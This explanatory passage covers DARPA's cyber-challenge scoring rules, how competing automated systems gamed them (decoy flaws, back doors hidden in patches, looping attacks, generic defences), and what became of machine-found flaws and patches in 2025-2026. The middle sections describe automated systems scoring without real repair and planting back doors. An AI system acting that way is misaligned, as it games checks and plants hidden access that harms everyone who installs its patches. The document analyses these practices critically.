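For a PoV or a patch, the total time was the length of the task. For a verdict, it ran from the arrival of the report to the deadline. A patch submitted three hours into a twelve-hour task had τ = 0.875 and was worth 5.25 points. Each further hour reduced its value by a quarter of a point, or by half a point in a six-hour task. Teams that replaced a patch with a better one therefore lost points for the delay, because the later submission normally counted.

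Three teams delayed submitting their riskiest patches, those written without a PoV, even though later patches earned fewer points. According to Zhang and colleagues, Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes before submitting one, FuzzingBrain's waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. FuzzingBrain could therefore earn at most 4.5 points for such a patch, and Lacrosse just over 3.

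A **bundle** was a team's declaration that a PoV, a patch or one of the organisers' SARIF reports concerned the same flaw. It needed at least two of the three to be worth anything:

bundle = ± (½ × (PoV points + patch points) + b)

The half applied only if the bundle contained both a PoV and a patch. The extra term b was 1 for correctly matching a report with a PoV, 2 for a patch, 3 for both, and 0 if the bundle contained no report. A complete bundle could therefore add 7 points, and one with only a PoV and a patch could add 4.

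If any pairing was wrong, the sign became negative. Zhang and colleagues explain that a correct bundle saves developers some investigation and a wrong one wastes their time. They put the largest possible loss at 7 points, but DARPA's guide sets b to zero for a wrong bundle, which would limit the loss to 4.

### The accuracy multiplier, in one example

Let r be the share of a team's counted submissions in a task that were accurate:

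r = accurate ÷ (accurate + inaccurate)

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Inaccurate submissions included invalid PoVs, failed or surplus patches, wrong or replaced verdicts, and wrong or duplicate bundles. DARPA wanted the multiplier to cancel any gain from guessing.

Suppose that as soon as the task opens, a system submits the forty As for the example parser, a patch, and a bundle linking the two. The table compares a correct patch with one that fails to fix the flaw. For simplicity, all submissions have their full time value.

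| | Correct patch | Patch that does not stop the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 2 |
| Patch | 6 | 0 |
| Bundle | ½ × (2 + 6) = 4 | −½ × (2 + 0) = −1 |
| Sum | 12 | 1 |
| Accurate share, r | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 65/81 ≈ 0.80 |
| Task score | **12** | **about 0.8** |

The PoV alone would have earned 2 points, so the bad patch and the bundle together lowered the score by 1.2 points. Most of that loss came from the bundle. Without the bundle, the sum would have been 2 and r would have been ½, for a score of 2 × 0.9375 = 1.875.

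This makes it possible to calculate when a doubtful patch was worth submitting. If p is the probability that the patch is right, then submitting it without a bundle gives an expected score of

8p + 1.875 × (1 − p)

This exceeds the 2 points for the PoV alone when p is more than about 2%. To maximize its score, a system should therefore have submitted even a patch with a 2.5% chance of being right. Adding the bundle made sense once p exceeded about 21%.

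One bad guess was cheap, but repeated guessing was not:

| Accurate share, r | 90% | 75% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

For very small r, the multiplier is close to 4r, so doubling the number of wrong submissions roughly halves the score for the whole task, including the points for genuine discoveries. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers chose this curve to discourage spam while leaving room for experimental techniques.

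A patch that failed the functional tests scored zero but did not change r. One reason was that developers often revise patches after a failed test. Another, according to DARPA, was that a system might have no way to run the tests itself. Suppose a team submitted the forty As and one patch for the parser, without a bundle. The team would score 2 with the blanket refusal, which breaks the parser completely. It would score 1.875 with the length-40 filter, which handles every ordinary message correctly, if any of the pooled PoVs used another length. The difference reflects what a developer would learn from an ordinary test run, which would expose the blanket refusal before anyone merged it but might leave the filter looking finished.

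### How the penalty changed the ranking

Zhang and colleagues break down each team's final score by kind of submission. The points in their table already include the multiplier, and the last column shows how many points it removed in total.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Final score | Lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 0.4 |
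| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 16.3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

Before the penalty, Theori had about 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. DARPA had set prizes of $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so the lost points cost Theori $1.5 million.

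Ordinary errors lowered scores very little. About one in six of Team Atlanta's counted patches was inaccurate, yet it lost only 0.4 points. DARPA applied the multiplier to each task separately, so the penalty depended on how a team's errors were distributed. A team with a correct PoV, patch and bundle in each of ten tasks would have 120 points before the multiplier. If it also made one wrong submission in each task, r would be ¾ everywhere and it would lose about half a point in total. If it made all ten wrong submissions in one task, r would fall to 3/13 there and it would lose about 4.2 points. The penalty therefore fell mainly on bursts of bad submissions, the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found for Theori and FuzzingBrain.

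Theori's aggressive approach may still have been reasonable. According to Team Atlanta, Theori scored with three correct patches for flaws it had no PoV for. After the 45-minute wait, those patches could have earned as much as 17 points, about what the penalty took away. But the published totals don't show how much of the penalty came from patches without a PoV rather than from duplicates or bad PoVs, which Theori could have filtered out without giving up those three patches.

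The breakdown also shows how much the ranking depended on repair. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for PoVs than any team except Team Atlanta, but it lost most of its chances for patch and bundle points because of the bug in its patch submissions, and finished sixth.

### Scoring well without repairing flaws

Price and colleagues say that the maxim "you get what you measure" guided their design in 2016. Several teams found ways to score well that had little to do with finding and repairing flaws.

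Teams deleted padding (the embedded PDF and its checksum code) from their programs to offset the overhead of adding generic defences. One such defence is *control-flow integrity*, which checks that a program jumps only to places its programmer intended. The organisers had not banned such defences, but did not think applying them everywhere would advance the field.

The organisers also kept some details of the measurements vague, partly to prevent gaming. Teams had to work them out from practice events and, before the final, from matches against a test opponent called the sparring partner. Price and colleagues concluded that the details were too ambiguous, because some teams modelled the overhead incorrectly.

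Generic defences were a problem for DARPA because a machine that applied the same protection to every program could score as well as one that had diagnosed a particular flaw. A company that runs a vulnerable service might be happy with such a defence if it had no drawbacks.

The timing rules, by contrast, discouraged a defence that DARPA wanted to see. Teams could place filters in front of their services to block attacks, and the organisers had expected them to move a lot of work into these filters. Most teams avoided them altogether, some because they couldn't predict how much the delay would lower their scores. The few filters that teams did use were simple and ended a connection if its data resembled a reference to the secret page.

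One team wrote PoVs that first scored normally and then put the rival's program into an endless loop. Because the rival's services shared a computer, the loop could also reduce the availability of its other services. Price and colleagues nicknamed this a "Type 3 PoV". The rival would have had trouble finding the cause, because the services that lost points might not be the one under attack.

DARPA allowed only ten attempts per round, to try to prevent attacks that just overload a service. But at up to 15 seconds each, ten attempts could still keep the processor busy for 150 seconds of a round that could be as short as 240 seconds. Price and colleagues did not analyse whether the loops measurably lowered anyone's score, but they considered it plausible because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by accident.

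DARPA knew that shared equipment could cause problems. One competitor had overloaded its own network filter in testing, found that all its services degraded, and asked for a separate virtual filter for each program. DARPA refused, saying that real defenders also have to cope with load and competition for resources.

Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a few teams sent generic ones whenever they had nothing better. One team, for example, guessed the secret bytes at random. Price and colleagues point out that the extra traffic also gave rivals more to filter and analyse. It could hide a real attack, which a rival might otherwise have found in its network traffic and reused against the team that wrote it.

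**Decoy flaws.** One team planted an unreachable buffer overflow in most of its replacement binaries. The decoy repaired nothing, but the security term counted only successful attacks, so distracting a rival helped the team's score as much as stopping it with a real patch.

Teams had some warning that replacement binaries could be hostile. One competitor studied the binaries from the qualifier and found that some disrupted its analysis software. When it asked whether DARPA would provide extra protection in the final, DARPA said no.

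**Back doors.** Every machine could download its rivals' replacement binaries and deploy them as its own, as DARPA confirmed when a competitor asked. Several teams responded by putting back doors in their patches, which are hidden ways into a program, so that they could break into any rival that copied one. No machine deployed a rival's binary containing a back door during the final.

Price and colleagues had expected this and saw it as a deterrent to copying. It was a reasonable defence against rivals in a closed contest. Outside a contest, the same practice would let the supplier of a security patch break into every system that installed it.

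### The conduct rules for 2025

The 2025 systems repaired copies of software that people use, and DARPA hoped maintainers would adopt the technology, so it did not treat deceptive patches as an acceptable strategy. DARPA's guide lists conduct that could disqualify a team, in addition to submissions that only score zero.

The list includes "Superman defenses", patches that evade the sanitizer, and any patch that adds new functionality or is meant to score without finding and fixing a vulnerability. The guide doesn't mention decoys or back doors, but this wording seems to cover both.

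Other rules dealt with shortcuts that existed only because the organisers had planted flaws in public projects. For example, a system with its own copy of curl could have compared it with the version in the task. The differences would have included the planted flaws, so the system would not have needed to understand the code. DARPA banned such comparisons and attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. It also barred teams from training a model to act as a lookup table that matched projects with known vulnerabilities and then trying them all.

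DARPA acknowledged that it could not rule out loopholes in the formula, so it included a general rule against exploiting the scoring without addressing vulnerabilities. It reserved the right to add rules at any time and encouraged teams to ask if they were unsure whether a strategy was acceptable.

A referee can't enforce most of these rules just by running a program, because someone has to judge whether a patch is realistic or whether a new function serves the repair. DARPA therefore planned to audit the submissions and results, which brought back some of the expert review that automatic scoring was supposed to avoid.

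Patches need review even when nobody is cheating. In the laboratory experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some patches passed every automatic check but left the vulnerability open or added a new bug, even though the agents that wrote them were, as far as anyone could tell, trying to repair the software. A deliberately hidden flaw would be at least as hard to detect by testing, since whoever planted it could make sure that ordinary inputs never triggered it. In 2016 the referee ran functional tests on the replacement binaries in every round they were in service, but the organisers heard about the back doors from the teams, in interviews after the event.

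## Machine-found flaws and patches outside the competitions

In the competitions, DARPA supplied the harnesses, ran the functional tests and replayed every rival's attack. Elsewhere, whoever finds a flaw often also has to write the harness, choose the tests and decide whether the result is worth reporting, and the project's maintainers make the final decision. Crashing inputs are still useful, because a maintainer can run one as easily as a referee can. Patches are harder to check without attacks from seven competing teams, and the main programmes that send machine-written patches to open-source projects still rely on human reviewers.

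### What became of the final's unplanned flaws

Three published counts of the real flaws the systems found in the 2025 final differ. When it announced the results, DARPA counted 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java, with patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Woeste (2026), in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which took on closing out the findings for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation.

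None of the three explains the difference. Timing probably accounts for much of it, since DARPA announced its figure at the end of the contest and the others had months to sort the crashes. The total also depends on whether several similar crashes count as one flaw. The distinction between planted and real flaws was also unclear. Zhang and colleagues mention that a few of the planted flaws were real ones that the organisers had found while preparing the contest or taken from unreported findings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. The organisers had introduced some of the unplanned flaws by accident, so those would not exist in the public software.

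These counts treat a flaw as "patched" if a competing system produced a patch for it, whether or not a project adopted the patch. Team Atlanta's developers judged 10 of their system's 14 patches for unplanned flaws to be wrong, so there may be fewer than 11 or 12 usable patches.

OSTIF gave the list of findings to Ada Logics, a security company with long fuzzing experience, and asked it to report only proven bugs. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 after several rounds of testing, with help from the teams and Kudu Dynamics. The coordinators then privately sent each project the PoVs with advice on repair. According to Zhang and colleagues, they kept the details secret until the project released a fix or 90 days had passed.

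Even so, a few of the 27 had disappeared because the projects changed their code between the contest and the retest. OSS-Fuzz had already found another, but the project had not yet fixed it. Others did not count as security flaws because they fell outside a project's *threat model*, its statement of which attacks it tries to withstand. Under Apache POI's threat model, users should expect any type of exception when they process a document, so an exception alone is not a vulnerability. In the final, a PoV of this kind could have earned the full two points.

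Woeste suspects that the competing teams caused some of the early fixes. They had given their fuzzing harnesses to the projects before Ada Logics finished its work, and the harnesses probably found the same bugs again. Unlike a written report of a single flaw, a harness can keep producing reproducible reports each time the code changes.

Woeste lists six affected projects. The organisers had planted no flaws in two of them, the monitoring system HertzBeat and a tool for converting healthcare data, so these tasks served DARPA's purpose in including them. PDFBox and POI are not on the list, although Zhang and colleagues found more than half of their 25 flaws in those two projects. POI's threat model may partly explain this. Woeste doesn't say how many reports maintainers accepted or how many machine-written patches they merged, only that patches accompanied the reports in several cases.

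### The finalists' systems after the contest

DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, and no more than $10,000 for any one project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they dealt with maintainers. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000.

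Some teams have also published their own results. The table combines figures from Woeste and FuzzingBrain. Some of these flaws may also be among the 83.

| Team | Flaws reported | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 (69%) | 36 (58%) |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 17 (68%) | 9 (36%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Not given | Not given |

An unconfirmed report may still be correct. FuzzingBrain reports its own false-positive rate as below 5%. If that rate applies to the 62 reports, at most three were wrong and at least 16 were still waiting for confirmation in February 2026. The maintainers of BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had fixed none of the five flaws the team sent them, while the maintainers of simdutf, a text-conversion library, quickly released a fix.

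FuzzingBrain has had to do much of the referee's work itself. Its system uses a language model to write the harnesses, then typically fuzzes each target for more than 20 hours with AddressSanitizer. The team reports a crash only if the harness's logic is correct and the harness calls the software properly, enters the program at a suitable point, and doesn't cross a security boundary that an attacker couldn't cross.

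These tests matter more when a machine has written the harness. A harness that gave the example parser a false message length, for instance, could make sound code crash every time. During the contest, DARPA's organisers decided whether the harness was at fault, but now the team has to judge its own work.

The published list suggests that the team counts some flaws that DARPA would not have. Two of its six findings in CUPS, the printing system, seem from their names to be errors in the fuzzing harnesses rather than the printing code. CUPS's developers fixed both, but neither would have earned points in the final.

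The list also includes flaws that would have earned nothing in the final because they don't crash the program. One in CUPS could redirect people to another website during login, and one in curl let a reused connection bypass authentication. Maintainers fixed both. PDFBox's maintainers also fixed three flaws in which a malformed file made Java raise an error. POI's threat model would probably have excluded these, so the acceptance rate depends a lot on the project.

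Theori has turned its system into a commercial product called Xint and has found flaws in the databases Redis, Postgres and MariaDB, as well as in Linux and Apple's XNU kernel. Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. It had to build a new system because manufacturers usually supply the software in those devices as binaries. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators don't see how the systems would fit their equipment, some believe their own staff are sufficient, and others can't get permission.

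Cost is also an obstacle for small projects. Zhang and colleagues note that the competing systems spent hundreds of dollars per task on large groups of cloud machines, while a volunteer needs a cheap system that runs on one computer. Team Atlanta gave $2 million of its prize to a laboratory at Georgia Tech, partly to keep running its system on open-source projects, and began work on a version for a single workstation.

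OSS-CRS, a framework that Team Atlanta has used for its recent discoveries, is another attempt to solve this problem. It can run any compatible CRS on any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, and it limits each system's spending on computing and language models. The harnesses come from OSS-Fuzz, as they did for the 2025 final, so much of what was used to check results in the competition is still available for these projects.

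OSS-CRS can also run several systems together and choose the patch most likely to be correct. This did at least as well as the best single system, but wrong patches still got through. The framework's developers manually reviewed 630 machine-written patches and found 20% to 40% of them wrong, although all had passed every automatic check. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation, who announced that OpenSSF would host the framework, concluded that people must stay involved.

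### How Google checks its patches

Google has built the closest everyday equivalent of the 2025 final. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced in July that OSS-Fuzz would send some of its crashes to CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind. OSS-Fuzz provides the crashing input and the source code, and CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. Google then confirms in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functionality tests. During the trial phase, Google's engineers also read each patch before a maintainer sees it.

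Apart from that reading, Kilian and Ingram describe the usual steps for a plausible patch. No rival teams supply PoVs to test the patch, so it might stop only the particular input that OSS-Fuzz found. OSS-Fuzz offers some protection because it keeps running after the maintainers merge a patch. If someone repaired the example parser with the length-40 filter, OSS-Fuzz would soon send a name of another length and report the overflow again. It would be much less likely to detect a patch that distorted the colours of an image.

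Google has limited the service to memory errors in C and C++ projects. Sanitizers give the most useful reports for these flaws. The limit excludes the infinite loops in Java libraries that no system in the final could handle.

CodeMender can apply stricter checks than these. The Decoder's *Google's CodeMender is designed to automatically find and fix security flaws* lists fuzzing, differential testing and SMT solvers among its methods. An SMT solver is an automatic solver that could find the mistake in a patch that allows 17-letter names. Google DeepMind (2025) also described a language-model judge that compares a function before and after the repair. If the judge finds a difference in behaviour, CodeMender revises the patch.

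When DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025, its researchers reviewed every patch before submission. Over six months, they had placed 72 security fixes in open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code, according to the announcement quoted in TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. These fixes are stronger evidence than 72 patches that had only passed tests, because both Google's researchers and the projects' maintainers had approved them. But calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of patches that the reviewers discarded and the number that maintainers refused. Kilian and Ingram give no acceptance rate for the newer service either.

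They make the bolder claim that OSS-Fuzz's vulnerability reports have a false-positive rate near zero, while AI agents that scan code often produce many false reports. The near-zero rate is plausible if any reproducible crash counts as a true report. By that standard, however, the exceptions that POI's maintainers tell users to expect would also be true positives.

### What maintainers receive

Language models have made it easy to produce written descriptions of flaws. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), people without expertise can now easily find real vulnerabilities, and can just as easily write convincing reports of ones that don't exist. Many maintainers work in their spare time, and the reports already overwhelm them.

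Requiring an input that reproduces the flaw would filter out many of the invented reports with little work for the maintainer. It wouldn't reduce the work of handling real flaws, each of which would still need a repair, a release and an announcement. Requiring the input to cause a crash would also discourage useful reports of flaws that don't cause one, such as the authentication bypass in curl.

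Unwanted patches cause similar trouble. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that for many projects, the work of sorting and reviewing large numbers of AI-generated patches has outweighed their benefit. In response, many developers have published rules on AI contributions. Google says it reads each project's rules first and sends nothing if the project restricts AI-written code. Projects can also opt out of the patches in their OSS-Fuzz settings.

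OpenSSF and OSTIF want people to check the machines' reports and patches before passing them on to maintainers, as Ada Logics did after the final. Woeste also recommends that a CRS read a project's documentation and drop findings that the project doesn't regard as security flaws. Such a system would not have reported the exceptions in POI.

The FuzzingBrain team similarly found, when reporting flaws, that the quickest way to get one fixed was to send a clear report with a proposed patch and the smallest input that triggers the flaw. For the example parser, that input would be a 17-letter name instead of a file of several megabytes that contains one. But the maintainers still have to decide whether the proposed patch is right, and sometimes the people who know the code best can't agree on a fix.

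### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released an emergency update for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that attackers were already using the flaws. The security company Wiz said that at least one of them affected every version of PHP released in the previous decade.

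The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarises the Foundation's explanation for the delay. Every repair the developers considered might break existing websites, create a new way to overload a server or require changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

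That changed on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. Calif credits another researcher with the original discovery and a working exploit. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits of PHP, and people had used tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP's code earlier in the year. The foundation said these reports had made the full impact clear, and its security developers made fixing the problem their top priority.

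This history fits the argument for proofs of vulnerability. A description of the weakness left doubt about how much it mattered, and a demonstration that an attacker could take over a server removed that doubt. But the demonstration didn't make the repair easier. The developers still had to choose between options with the same drawbacks, and the fix came out ten weeks later.

In the last days before the announcement, rumours about the flaws appeared on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. It also accused Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, of releasing the fix a few hours before everyone else. An early release would let an attacker compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw, much as rival machines could study replacement binaries in the 2016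 final. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

*Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported that companies and governments around the world took websites offline that day. VirusTotal, a service that examines suspicious files, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. About 85,000 of them, less than 2%, had been running the latest releases available before the emergency update. At least 758,000 were running versions that PHP's developers no longer support, which had no official patch. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

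Faster discovery therefore moved the bottleneck to the people who repair flaws and install updates. The flaw remained unrepaired for about two years while developers debated how to fix it, and after the release every operator of a PHP website had to install the update.

### Patching and the outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of technology failures interrupted email, banking and air travel, mostly in the United States. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) collected the explanations that the organisations had given:

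| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Partly a failed server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Failure during "scheduled routine maintenance" |

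The US government said it had no indication that the failures were connected or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage.

Officials attributed only the NSA's failure directly to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that staff patched systems after the PHP alert and some then failed to restart as expected. This is compatible with the NSA's own explanation, since patching is a normal part of maintenance. Microsoft did not immediately say what its network fix was for, so it may or may not have concerned security.

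Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said more generally that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works," according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Several security specialists also considered hurried patching a likely factor in the outages, although the causes of most remained unclear.

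The number of patches makes their view plausible. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that organisations now install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. Such patches change components that many other programs depend on. His company sells automated attack testing, so it has an interest in the subject, but Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also said that patching on this scale can cause problems.

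Neither Clayton nor Rubio said that a machine had written any of the patches involved. The outages are evidence about the speed and volume of patching, which AI contributes to by finding more flaws. They don't show that machine-written patches are worse than human-written ones.

DARPA's checks in 2025 could not measure whether a patch would cause trouble in a working organisation, because the competition server tested each patch on a separate copy of one program. A patch can pass such a test and still cause trouble if other software relies on the old behaviour, or if a machine that hasn't restarted for a year fails to start again. The 2016 final came closer to the conditions in a working organisation because a team's services shared one computer.

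### Whether to install patches automatically

An organisation could let a machine install every patch that passes its tests. Attackers would then have less time to exploit a flaw, and the PHP figures show how slowly many systems get updates otherwise. Kilian and Ingram say one aim of Google's service is to shorten the period of exposure, and they describe the review by Google's engineers as temporary. But Google only proposes patches, and each project's maintainers still decide whether to merge them.

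Some wrong patches pass every automatic check. Operators of critical infrastructure have a further reason for caution, because they often run customised equipment on which they struggle to test any patch. Andrew Carney, who manages the programme at DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that a lot of the time in conversations with these operators goes to discussing the systems' ability to validate patches.

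A rough calculation shows when a delay for human review is worthwhile. Let w be the share of patches that are wrong and c the share of wrong patches that a reviewer catches. Let B be the cost of installing a bad patch, e the chance that an attacker uses the flaw during the delay, and L the cost of that attack. Ignoring the reviewer's pay, the delay is worthwhile if

w × c × B > e × L

The review of 630 patches suggests that w is about 0.3. If a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong patches, the left side is 0.24 × B. One starting point for e is a count by Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who said that people had publicly disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. With e at 0.014, review is worthwhile if a bad patch costs more than about 6% as much as a successful attack.

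For most flaws, the case for review is stronger than this. The 1.4% covers attacks on anyone in the world over several months, and the risk to one organisation during a week's delay is usually much smaller. But some attacks go unnoticed, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

Attacks on the PHP flaws, by contrast, had begun by the day of the release. If an unpatched website had an even chance of being attacked while its operator reviewed the patch, review would be worthwhile only if a bad patch did more than twice as much damage as the attack. Few websites would meet that condition, so installing the update at once was reasonable even for operators who normally test first. Bressers argues that defenders with limited resources should work out which vulnerabilities need attention first.

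Operators can also reduce the risk of waiting. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, added filters against the PHP attacks at 3:02 a.m. UTC on the day of the release. A filter can give an operator time to test the patch, but it doesn't repair the flaw, and attackers may find a way around it. Taking a website offline removes the risk but causes the outage that the operator was trying to avoid.

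Installing a patch on a few machines first limits the damage from a faulty patch, and works best when the fault shows up quickly. Microsoft began installing its network fix in the summer, but the defect did not cause the outage until November, when the company upgraded its servers.
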